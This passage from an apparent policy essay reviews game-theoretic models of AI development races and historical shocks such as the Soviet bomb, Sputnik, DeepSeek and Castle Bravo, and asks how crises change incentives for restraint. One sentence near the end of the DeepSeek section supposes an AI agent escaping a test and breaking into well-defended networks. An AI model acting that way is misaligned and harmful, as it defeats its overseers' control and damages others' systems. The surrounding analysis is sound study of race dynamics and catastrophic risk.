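Leading is worth 6 more than following in both columns, which is the cancellation effect again. But both sides would much rather that nobody deployed, and each would wait if it were sure the other would wait.

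How sure would it have to be? A state that waits gets 0 if its rival also waits, and becomes the follower if its rival doesn't. Comparing this with the payoff from deploying first shows that waiting is better when the chance that the rival waits is above:

(πV − I) / ((1 − π)D)

The numerator is the advantage of leading over following, and the denominator is the expected harm from the shared disaster. When D is 100, the state needs to be 30% confident that its rival will wait, but when D is 1,000, it needs to be only 3% confident. A worse disaster therefore makes restraint much easier here, although it had no effect in Tan's comparison.

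Tan's contrast with nuclear weapons supports the same conclusion. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war does discourage a first strike. Tan's threshold for a first strike has the same form as V_S in a winner-takes-all race. The AI race would resemble that standoff as long as each side believed the other would hold back.

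In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race in which mutual restraint is possible. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If both move at the same pace, each has a one-half chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

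Accelerating alone therefore brings an advantage of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each accelerates regardless of what the other does. If c is greater, they are in a coordination game, in which each wants to do what the other does. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, accelerating alone is worth 20 before subtracting c. The table gives one country's payoff.

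| Its choice, and its rival's | c = 10 | c = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, a country whose rival is holding back gets 70 by accelerating and 60 by holding back, so it gains by accelerating. When c is 30, it would lose by accelerating. If the rival is already accelerating, though, accelerating is better by 20 in both columns. The shared cost cancels, as it does for Tan, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large c becomes. A bigger danger only adds a second equilibrium, in which both hold back.

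As before, the confidence a country needs is the advantage of accelerating divided by the shared cost, which comes to two thirds when c is 30 and 10% when c is 200. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, where they call this situation a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than one chance in nine that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman infer that an agreement can last without perfect inspections.

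Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, whereas he describes states that are already racing and expect their rivals to keep accelerating. If that expectation is correct, he is right and the size of the disaster makes no difference. So the dispute depends on what each state expects the other to do. A disaster could change those expectations, because both governments would see it at the same time and know that the other had seen it. It could also destroy whatever trust they had, particularly if one blamed the other.

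Companies may find it no easier to stop together. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh find that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If companies can't monitor each other well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out, hoping the others give up first.

Abraham and colleagues also extend their model to a race over many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. Until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI, which can make restraint worthwhile. In the example with c at 10, suppose there is a 90% chance in each round that AGI doesn't arrive. For cooperation to last, holding back together then has to return about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance falls to 50%, the difference has to be 10. A crisis that persuades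 governments that AGI is close could therefore undo their cooperation, unless it also persuades them that c is large enough to outweigh the advantage of accelerating.

### When developers choose how careful to be

In Tan's comparison, a state can't make the world safer by taking more care itself, because the chance of safety is the same whether it leads or follows. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses its level of safety. A team's score is its capability minus the safety precautions it takes, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster.

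Armstrong and colleagues value a team's own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, when skill matters about as much as willingness to cut corners, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

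| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Enmity measures how bad a team considers losing compared with a disaster, so a crisis can lower it without making the teams any friendlier. A team that values winning at 100, and both losing and a disaster at 0, has an enmity of 1. If an accident convinces it that a disaster would be worth −100, losing is halfway between the best outcome and the worst, and its enmity falls to 0.5. This drop lowers the chance of disaster in every row of the table. Fear of disaster reduces the risk in this model because a team that takes more precautions makes its own victory safer. But a crisis that made losing look worse, perhaps by revealing how a rival meant to use its AI, would raise enmity.

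Less intuitively, more information can increase the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. With five teams and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 80% if no team knows anything and 83% in the model's other two information cases. The number of teams also matters, so merging companies into a national project could reduce the danger within one country.

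### Companies that can slow down and speed up again

In most of these models, each player decides once, but real companies can slow down for a few months, see what their rivals do and then change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed continuously, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

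Their result depends on how high that risk is. If it is low, the firms can sustain racing but not pacing, which here means that neither firm moves ahead of safety research. Above a first cutoff, they could end up in either pattern. Above a second, higher cutoff, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a leading firm would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never did.

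In one of their numerical examples, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1 on their scale of risk. An accident that raised the firms' estimate of the risk from 0.3 to 0.7 could then lead them to slow to the pace of safety research, but wouldn't guarantee it. If safety research moved at 90% of the firms' top speed, all else equal, the cutoffs would be 0.1 and 0.2. The original estimate of 0.3 would already be above both, so no accident would be needed. Faster safety research makes slowing down easier because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

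The disaster hits both firms equally, as in Tan's model, but its size matters because each firm can make a disaster less likely by slowing down, at least when it is in the lead. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the firms care only about profits, so pacing would be even easier if managers cared about the harm to everyone else.

The exception is when capabilities are already too far ahead of safety. The leader then prefers to keep racing forever, because safety would take too long to catch up and existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime. An accident that reveals this gap may therefore come too late to help.

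### Leaders and laggards

A disaster may also affect the leader and the laggard differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes no such risk and can still win, though less often. The model sets the value of a safe victory at 1 and measures the loss from a catastrophe, C, on the same scale.

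Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. In this model, both race when C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of victory, is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, so fear of a catastrophe can stop the race without trust. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Fear alone is enough only if a state that pauses can still sometimes win.

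The outcome changes when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states chose the same policy. The leader will pause, even against a racing rival, once C is above about 1.4, but the laggard won't stop racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". A crisis that raised both states' estimate of C from 1 to 2 would lead to subversion.

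An experiment with human players gives this some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind chose unsafe development more readily, and that players responded to their opponent's last move. If real developers behave like this, a crisis will have more effect on a company that is comfortably ahead than on one trying to catch up. However, people playing a simplified game may have little in common with a board of directors or a head of state.

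States may also have more aggressive options. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China and finds that they sabotage each other if they play only once, even though cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth. A model in which states can only race or wait may therefore underestimate how aggressively a frightened government would act.

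### Changing the payoffs

Tan's remedy is to make unsafe deployment cost the leader something that it doesn't cost the follower. A regulator could require a developer to put money into escrow before deploying AGI, and keep it if the developer deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calls this cost D_private. Since only the leader pays it, it doesn't cancel:

V_P = (I + (1 − π)D_private) / ((1 − 2S)π)

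With the same numbers as before, a liability of 50 raises V_P from 12.5 to 25. If D is 100, a liability of 200 raises V_P to 62.5, where deployment breaks even for the two players combined. Tan's "double liability rule" sets the liability at twice D because two players would suffer the disaster. He concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin. But smaller sums still help, and the rule is more practical for disasters that people would survive.

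In the formula, the leader pays only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, whereas a developer in the scheme loses its money for skipping certification, even if nothing goes wrong. Under that stricter rule, a liability of 50 would raise V_P to 75, which is a good reason to penalise the lack of a certificate rather than wait for harm. Lawsuits after an accident can have a similar effect, but only on developers that expect to lose in court and still be in business to pay.

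Sharing the profits of AGI would reduce the fear of coming second. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement made in advance to do this. If the follower were sure of a quarter of the value, V_P would be 25, the same as with a liability of 50. At 40% it would be 62.5, and at 50% it would be infinite, since the follower would get half the value without paying for deployment. Neither side would then want to lead, even if the AGI were perfectly safe. Tan thinks waiting too long is better than deploying too soon.

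The follower's share may already be above zero. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the winner is less likely to gain a decisive advantage than advocates of racing suppose. But a follower's share of 10% would raise V_P only from 12.5 to about 15.6. A crisis could also make any promise to share less credible, because a government is unlikely to trust a rival that has just used AI as a weapon.

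Verification could ease or intensify the race, depending on how close a rival is to deploying AGI. If a state can confirm that its rival is years away, Tan expects it to stop worrying about preemption and wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right. But as the rival gets close, the same inspections would show that little time was left, and the state that was behind might deploy an unsafe system at the last moment. Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing a rival's capabilities can increase the danger.

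Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful because the firms in their model can respond to what they learn. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead until its rival finds out. If its internal models stay hidden for six months, and safety research moves at half the firm's top speed, it can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of risk, pacing can survive only if the delay in detection is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten that delay. Their model and Tan's both imply that inspectors should be in place early, while each side still has time to respond to the other.

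A national regulator could impose all these measures on companies, but two governments would have to agree to them and trust each other to keep paying.

### What each kind of crisis changes

A crisis eases the race when it raises V_P or lowers the confidence a player needs in its rival before it will wait, and intensifies the race when it does the opposite. Some crises change neither number but change how much confidence the players actually have in each other.

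| Kind of crisis | What it changes | V_P | Confidence needed to wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A disaster proves worse than people expected, and both sides would suffer equally | D rises | No change | Falls |
| An accident suggests that nobody can make AI reliably safe | π falls for both sides | Rises | Falls |
| An accident shows that a rival is careless | π_rival falls | Falls | Rises |
| A player's own system causes an accident | π_self falls | Rises for that player, falls for its rival | Falls for that player, rises for its rival |
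| An accident mainly hurts whoever deployed the system, or leads to liability | D_private rises | Rises | Falls |
| An attack shows how powerful AI has become | V rises, and S may fall | Falls if S does; otherwise V simply reaches it sooner | Rises |
| A rival turns out to be hostile or to have been racing in secret | Enmity rises and trust falls | No change | No change, but the players have less of it |
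| A crisis leads to effective inspections | Players detect cheating sooner | No change | No change, but the players have more of it |

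## How the Soviet bomb, Sputnik and DeepSeek affected caution and speed

According to most of these models, a player who learns that a rival is close behind, or already ahead, has a reason to hurry. Several well-known events are tests of this idea. The Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in 1949 and launched the first satellite in 1957. A program owned by Google beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model in 2025. In each case, people learned of a rival's success and had to decide whether to speed up.

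### The Soviet atomic bomb

American physicists had said since the war that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb. The first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, came four years and six weeks after the first American one. Most Washington officials were still astonished. The physicist Herbert York recalled in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that many of them had forgotten the estimate or never heard it.

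The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had done worse than the physicists. In 1946 its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and their later revisions made the estimate less accurate. According to Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, they still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date five days before the test. They had relied on prewar surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium. A source at a German chemical works had told them that the plant was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. Only a large uranium programme could use that much, but the analysts trusted the surveys. The National Security Archive records that the CIA's director later denied being taken by surprise, saying the agency was only "a few months" out.

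The most dramatic response available was to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic explosion to ignite hydrogen fuel and might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. American scientists had been thinking about it since 1942 without much urgency. Three senior physicists together spent about eleven months on it between 1947 and 1949, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989). Edward Teller, its keenest advocate, put it last on a list of meeting topics he drew up on 23 August 1949. Seven weeks later he was telling colleagues that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless".

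Teller had no evidence that the Soviets were close to a hydrogen bomb. Two other physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, warned Senator Brien McMahon that the Soviets might be ahead, partly because they reasoned that a country unable to match American production of ordinary atomic bombs had a strong incentive to go straight to a better weapon. John Manley, of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said Americans knew so little about Soviet work that they should stop assuming any timetable and strengthen their own position as rapidly as possible.

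Some of the country's most senior weapons scientists argued for restraint. J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. On 30 October 1949, the committee reported that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, within five years. All eight members present opposed making that effort. Six of them wanted an unconditional promise not to build the weapon, which they thought might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Soviets built one anyway, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke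 it.

In game theorists' terms, the majority denied that the race was winner-takes-all, because the side that came second could still deter the side that came first. Fermi and Rabi proposed that both sides wait, under conditions in which cheating would probably be detected.

The committee wanted to stop the Super but speed up other work on nuclear weapons. Its report, the most famous advice for restraint of the early nuclear age, also recommended studying a faster expansion of uranium and plutonium production, more work on battlefield weapons, and a programme of "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion fuel to make an atomic explosion more efficient. One member, Lee DuBridge, later calculated that each Super would use up materials for eight atomic bombs.

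The five atomic energy commissioners split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. Lilienthal's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), the chairman's memorandum to President Truman, records that all five agreed the arms race would intensify "in a new way" if both the United States and the Soviet Union went ahead. Even the two who favoured the bomb, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, suggested trying secret talks with Moscow first.

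Senator McMahon attacked the moral argument against the hydrogen bomb by asking Truman how one that scorched a thousand square miles differed from 143 atomic bombs that did the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whom Truman trusted, couldn't see how setting an example would persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm.

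Truman approved the hydrogen bomb project on 31 January 1950, at a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He announced that work would continue, and told officials to say nothing more about it without his permission. Galison and Bernstein cite a Gallup poll that found 73% of Americans in favour and 18% against. About half the respondents also said they would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

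The decision quickly sped up research. Los Alamos moved to a six-day week, and the United States tested a ten-megaton device in November 1952. Defence spending took longer to change. On the day he approved the bomb, Truman also ordered a review of national strategy, which produced a paper, NSC 68, recommending a huge military build-up. The likely cost unnerved him, so he asked for another study. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* suggests that the paper might have had little effect if North Korea had not invaded South Korea in June 1950. Truman had proposed $13 billion for defence in fiscal 1951, and the Council gives the eventual figure as $58 billion. That is presumably what Congress made available, because the Treasury paid out only about $24 billion that year. Without the Korean War, the Soviet bomb would probably have affected American weapons research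 far more than defence spending.

York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, later asked how dangerous it would have been to follow the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint. In the worst case he thought plausible, they would still have tested their first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they did, and the United States would have started a crash programme in 1953 and tested its own at about the same time. A few months' difference would hardly have mattered, because turning a prototype into an arsenal takes years. He thought it more likely that the Soviets would have been slower, because the 1952 American test showed them that a better design existed, and its fallout may have contained clues to how that design worked.

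York makes a good case that waiting would have been safe, but it is less clear what it would have achieved. By his account, both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, so the Soviets were not simply copying Truman. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design their bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. York thought a delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control, had come to power, but he put the chance of that working at much less than even.

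### Sputnik and the limits of public alarm

Sputnik should not have surprised anyone who followed the subject. The American and Soviet governments had both announced in 1955 that they planned to launch satellites, and in August 1957 the Soviets said they had tested an intercontinental missile. When Sputnik went up on 4 October, President Eisenhower saw an advantage in it. He wanted to send reconnaissance satellites over the Soviet Union, and a Soviet satellite had just crossed many countries' borders without a diplomatic protest. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, said the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", as quoted in American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*.

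Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air" and that it added nothing to the threat. He had quietly asked for an Army rocket to be ready as an alternative to the Navy's satellite project, but his public calm made many people think he was out of touch. Senator Richard Russell said the Russians now certainly had "the ultimate weapon", a missile that could carry a hydrogen bomb across an ocean. The missile took so long to prepare and was so vulnerable to attack that the Soviets only ever deployed four. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, began planning an investigation on the night Sputnik was launched. He saw an issue that mattered to the country and could also help his party and his career.

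Polls from the time only partly support the popular story that Sputnik terrified ordinary Americans. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them at an October 1958 seminar, recorded in the International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). In one national polling company's sample, 46% thought the United States was at least level with the Soviet Union, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 13% thought it had fallen dangerously behind. In Minnesota, 65% believed the country could launch its own satellite within 30 days. People in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, mostly answered a reporter with a grin and a joke. *American Reactions to Crisis* concludes that if there was any trauma, it was in Washington, where leaders took their cue from the newspapers and misjudged how much the public cared. The Smithsonian curator Michael Neufeld similarly calls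 the story of immediate public panic "hyperbolic" in Bunk's *Sputnik Launch 60 Years Ago Was Slow to Resonate With Americans*.

However, the magazine *American Heritage* reports that soon after Sputnik's launch, Gallup found that half of Americans believed the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. *Life* published an article called "The Case for Being Panicky". Within two weeks of the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) concluded that American prestige had suffered a severe blow.

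These findings don't necessarily conflict, since someone can believe that the Russians build better rockets without worrying much about it. Worry also probably grew during the autumn, as the Soviets put a dog into orbit in November and an American rocket exploded on its launch pad in December. Still, Washington began to act before most of the public was frightened. Even Soviet leaders were slow to recognize the importance of the first Sputnik. *Pravda* ran a modest notice of the launch on the first day and a triumphant front page on the second, after the Western reaction.

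The boldest demand for speed came from a committee that Eisenhower had set up months before Sputnik to study fallout shelters. Its report, known as the Gaither report after its first chairman, reached him on 7 November 1957. The committee warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground and proposed about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, more than half of it on shelters. Paul Nitze, who had led the work on NSC 68, helped write the report. Eisenhower rejected most of the spending, but the report's contents leaked to the press before Christmas.

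The leak fed the belief in a "missile gap". Some officials estimated that the Soviet Union would deploy hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Spy flights gave Eisenhower reason to doubt this, but he couldn't say so without revealing the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, but within months of his taking office, his officials acknowledged that it did not exist. The United States was ahead, yet it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

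Sputnik also led to new institutions. In February 1958 the Pentagon founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), partly to stop the armed services from squabbling over space projects. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), a civilian agency, opened that October. That year Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans and for teaching science and languages. Supporters of federal aid to schools had argued for it for years without success. Stewart McClure, who worked for the Senate committee responsible for education, realised that Sputnik could help get a bill past its opponents, and later took credit for putting the word "defense" in the act's title.

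Official US budget tables show how much spending changed. The figures are in billions of dollars for each fiscal year, without adjustment for inflation.

| Fiscal year | What had happened | Defence spending | NASA spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | Soviet atomic test, hydrogen bomb decision | 13.7 | not yet founded |
| 1953 | Three years of war in Korea | 52.8 | not yet founded |
| 1957 | Last full year before Sputnik | 45.4 | not yet founded |
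| 1959 | First full year after Sputnik's launch | 49.0 | 0.1 |
| 1961 | Eisenhower's last budget | 49.6 | 0.7 |
| 1964 | Apollo programme under way | 54.8 | 4.2 |

US defence spending nearly quadrupled after the invasion of South Korea, but rose by only 8% in the two years after 1957. NASA stayed small until Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing in 1961. Eisenhower's attempt to limit the reaction to Sputnik therefore worked better than his reputation at the time suggested, at least on spending.

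The United States still accepted some limits after Sputnik. On 31 October 1958, just over a year after the launch, it and Britain suspended nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union joined them within days. The United States did this while its engineers were working on missiles as fast as they could. This suggests that a government that feels behind in one part of a competition can still agree to stop another part.

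### AlphaGo and China's plan for AI

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built the program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017, it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and the authorities blocked live broadcasts of the match. Two months later, China's government published a national plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan, or about $150 billion.

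Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, popularised the idea that AlphaGo had been China's "Sputnik moment". Two professors who had advised the government said in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a profound impression on Chinese politicians. China published its national AI plan in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, but officials probably didn't write such a large plan in that time. Chinese ministries had already issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016, and the Obama administration published an AI research strategy that October, which gave Beijing another reason to act. AlphaGo probably sped up a policy that Chinese leaders were already pursuing.

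Hardly anyone in China seems to have argued for slowing down after AlphaGo, and a program's success at a board game gave them little reason to. The plan did include sections on law, ethics and safety, which may have mattered later but did not limit the ambition to lead.

### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company backed by a hedge fund, released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, released the previous September, R1 worked through problems step by step before answering, and it did about as well as o1 on many tests. Anyone could download R1. DeepSeek had already said that the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, cost about $5.6 million, which was very little by American standards.

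Markets took a week to react. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17% of its value, or almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if good models were so cheap to make. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" the day before, and President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry.

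As in 1957, there had been plenty of public warning. DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model in November and released V3 in December. The cost figure that frightened investors was easy to misread because it left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek's costs roughly fit the existing trend, and that the case for controlling chip exports was now stronger.

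R1 intensified competition between companies almost at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised it and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. How much OpenAI's schedule changed is unclear, because the reasoning model it released on 31 January had been due around then anyway. Before the market fell, Microsoft and Meta had announced plans to spend up to $80 billion and $65 billion respectively on data centres and other investment, and neither cut back. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned that a closer race was usually bad for safety, but few people in business or government took up the point.

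DeepSeek's effect on governments is easy to exaggerate. American policy turned sharply towards speed in early 2025. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) describes several steps in that turn, and their dates rule out DeepSeek's R1 as the cause.

| American measure | Date | Was R1 a cause? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A commission advises Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" AI programme | November 2024 | No |
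| New limits on exports of AI chips | December 2024 and January 2025 | No |
| President Biden orders agencies to speed up AI infrastructure | 14 January 2025 | No |
| President Trump repeals Biden's order on AI safety | 20 January 2025 | No, he had promised it during his campaign |
| Trump backs Stargate, a private data-centre project of up to $500 billion | 21 January 2025 | No, it had taken months to arrange |
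| Texas, New York and other states ban DeepSeek on government devices | From 31 January 2025 | Yes |
| Exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China require a licence | April 2025 | Partly |

Nvidia had made the H20 chip weak enough to sell in China under the existing rules. Officials had considered restricting it before R1 became known, and DeepSeek's success strengthened their case. Fear of DeepSeek may have prompted the restriction, but the restriction did not last long. By August the government had agreed to let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue.

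R1's clearest effect on policy was probably to change the arguments people used. People who wanted fewer rules and people who wanted tighter export controls had held those positions before January, but both groups could now point to a Chinese model that millions of Americans had installed on their phones.

### Why a rival's success is a poor guide to an accident

In all of these cases, the people who responded fastest already knew what they wanted to do, and the shock got others to listen. Teller had wanted a hydrogen bomb since the war, and supporters of school funding had bills in mind before Sputnik. These people also tended to overestimate the rival's lead, because secrecy or unfamiliarity left them guessing, and an official who guessed too low would look worse than one who guessed too high.

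An AI accident could produce the same rush for ready-made plans, but the plans adopted might be very different. None of these shocks gave anyone a new reason to distrust their own technology. A Soviet test didn't make American bombs seem more likely to go off by mistake, and R1 didn't suggest that OpenAI's models were out of control. In Tan's formula, a rival's success makes coming second look more likely or more harmful, but doesn't change a developer's estimate of its own chance of disaster. Oppenheimer's committee had to argue for restraint from general principles, while its opponents could point to fresh radioactive debris. An AI accident would give advocates of restraint recent evidence to cite.

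The cases are also famous because people responded to them. In 2021 General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, said that a Chinese hypersonic missile test was "very close" to a Sputnik moment. No new agency followed, and few people now remember the test. Most of the impressive things rivals have done probably changed very little. Only the DeepSeek case provides much evidence about companies competing for customers, since the responses to the other two came mainly from governments.

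These shocks are more relevant when one country's accident looks like an advance to another. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into well-defended networks, Americans might see a dangerous failure of control. Officials in Beijing would also learn that an American company had an agent capable of such break-ins, and might reasonably decide that they needed one too.

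## Accidents and near-disasters during the nuclear and space races

The United States and the Soviet Union both had serious accidents during the nuclear and space races, and in October 1962 they came close to nuclear war. These events resemble a possible AI crisis more closely than Sputnik does, because two states were still competing over a technology when people learned that it was dangerous to its own makers.

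### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and still the largest of any American test. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, would not react, but fast neutrons split it and released tritium, which made the fusion reaction far stronger.

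The wind carried fallout east over inhabited islands. American forces took about three days to evacuate 236 islanders, and many from Rongelap atoll suffered burns, hair loss and, years later, thyroid disease. Radioactive ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the area ships had been told to avoid. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

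The United States kept testing. The next bomb in the series exploded 26 days later and yielded 11 megatons, and four more followed by mid-May. Between 1954 and 1958, the number of tests per year rose from 6 to 77 in the United States and from 10 to 34 in the Soviet Union.

Safety measures changed only modestly. Commanders enlarged the danger zone to a circle about 850 miles across and became stricter about wind conditions for tests. These changes kept more people out of the fallout but did not reduce the amount produced. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence even used safety to argue for more testing, telling President Eisenhower in 1957 that their laboratory could develop bombs with almost no fallout if it could continue testing for several more years.

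The rivalry continued partly because Bravo was a technical success as well as an accident. The American device of 1952 had needed refrigerated liquid fuel and weighed more than 70 tons. Bravo showed that solid fuel worked in a bomb light enough for an aircraft to carry. The fallout also revealed some of the design. Japanese chemists found an unusual form of uranium in the ash from the boat, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat inferred that much of the bomb's energy came from splitting ordinary uranium around the fusion fuel. Several leading Soviet physicists drafted an article warning that a war with such weapons could end life on Earth. Their government did not publish it, and the physicists went on building the weapons.

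### The test moratorium

Bravo's main effect was on people outside both weapons programmes. A month after the test, Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a "standstill" in testing. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs, and Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations. During the 1956 American presidential campaign, Adlai Stevenson proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests, but he lost the election. The moratorium did not begin until more than four and a half years after Bravo.

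By then, both governments had other reasons to stop testing. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests and just before the Americans were due to begin one. Eisenhower's science advisers thought a halt would preserve the American lead. In August, experts from both sides reported that a network of about 170 monitoring stations on land could detect most tests. Once Eisenhower set a date for the suspension, American laboratories rushed to finish their work, conducting 37 tests and safety experiments in the last seven weeks before it began. An AI pause announced in advance could lead developers to rush in the same way.

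The moratorium stopped testing but not weapons production. The American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to about 22,200 in 1961, so the absence of tests did not mean that the arms race had stopped.

The two sides never built the monitoring network. New data suggested that underground tests were harder to detect than the experts had thought, and relations worsened after the Soviets shot down an American spy plane in May 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Two months later it exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than three times as powerful as Bravo. The Soviet government had announced its decision to resume testing beforehand, so the moratorium did not end through cheating. Neither side had made a binding promise, and Soviet leaders decided they had more to gain by testing.

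### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, withdrew the missiles after almost two weeks of confrontation. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. AI Frontiers cites Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war had been between one in three and even.

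Neither leader had full control of events. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed over Siberia. American destroyers also dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Americans learned about the torpedo only decades later, so the discovery could not have influenced the agreements of 1963.

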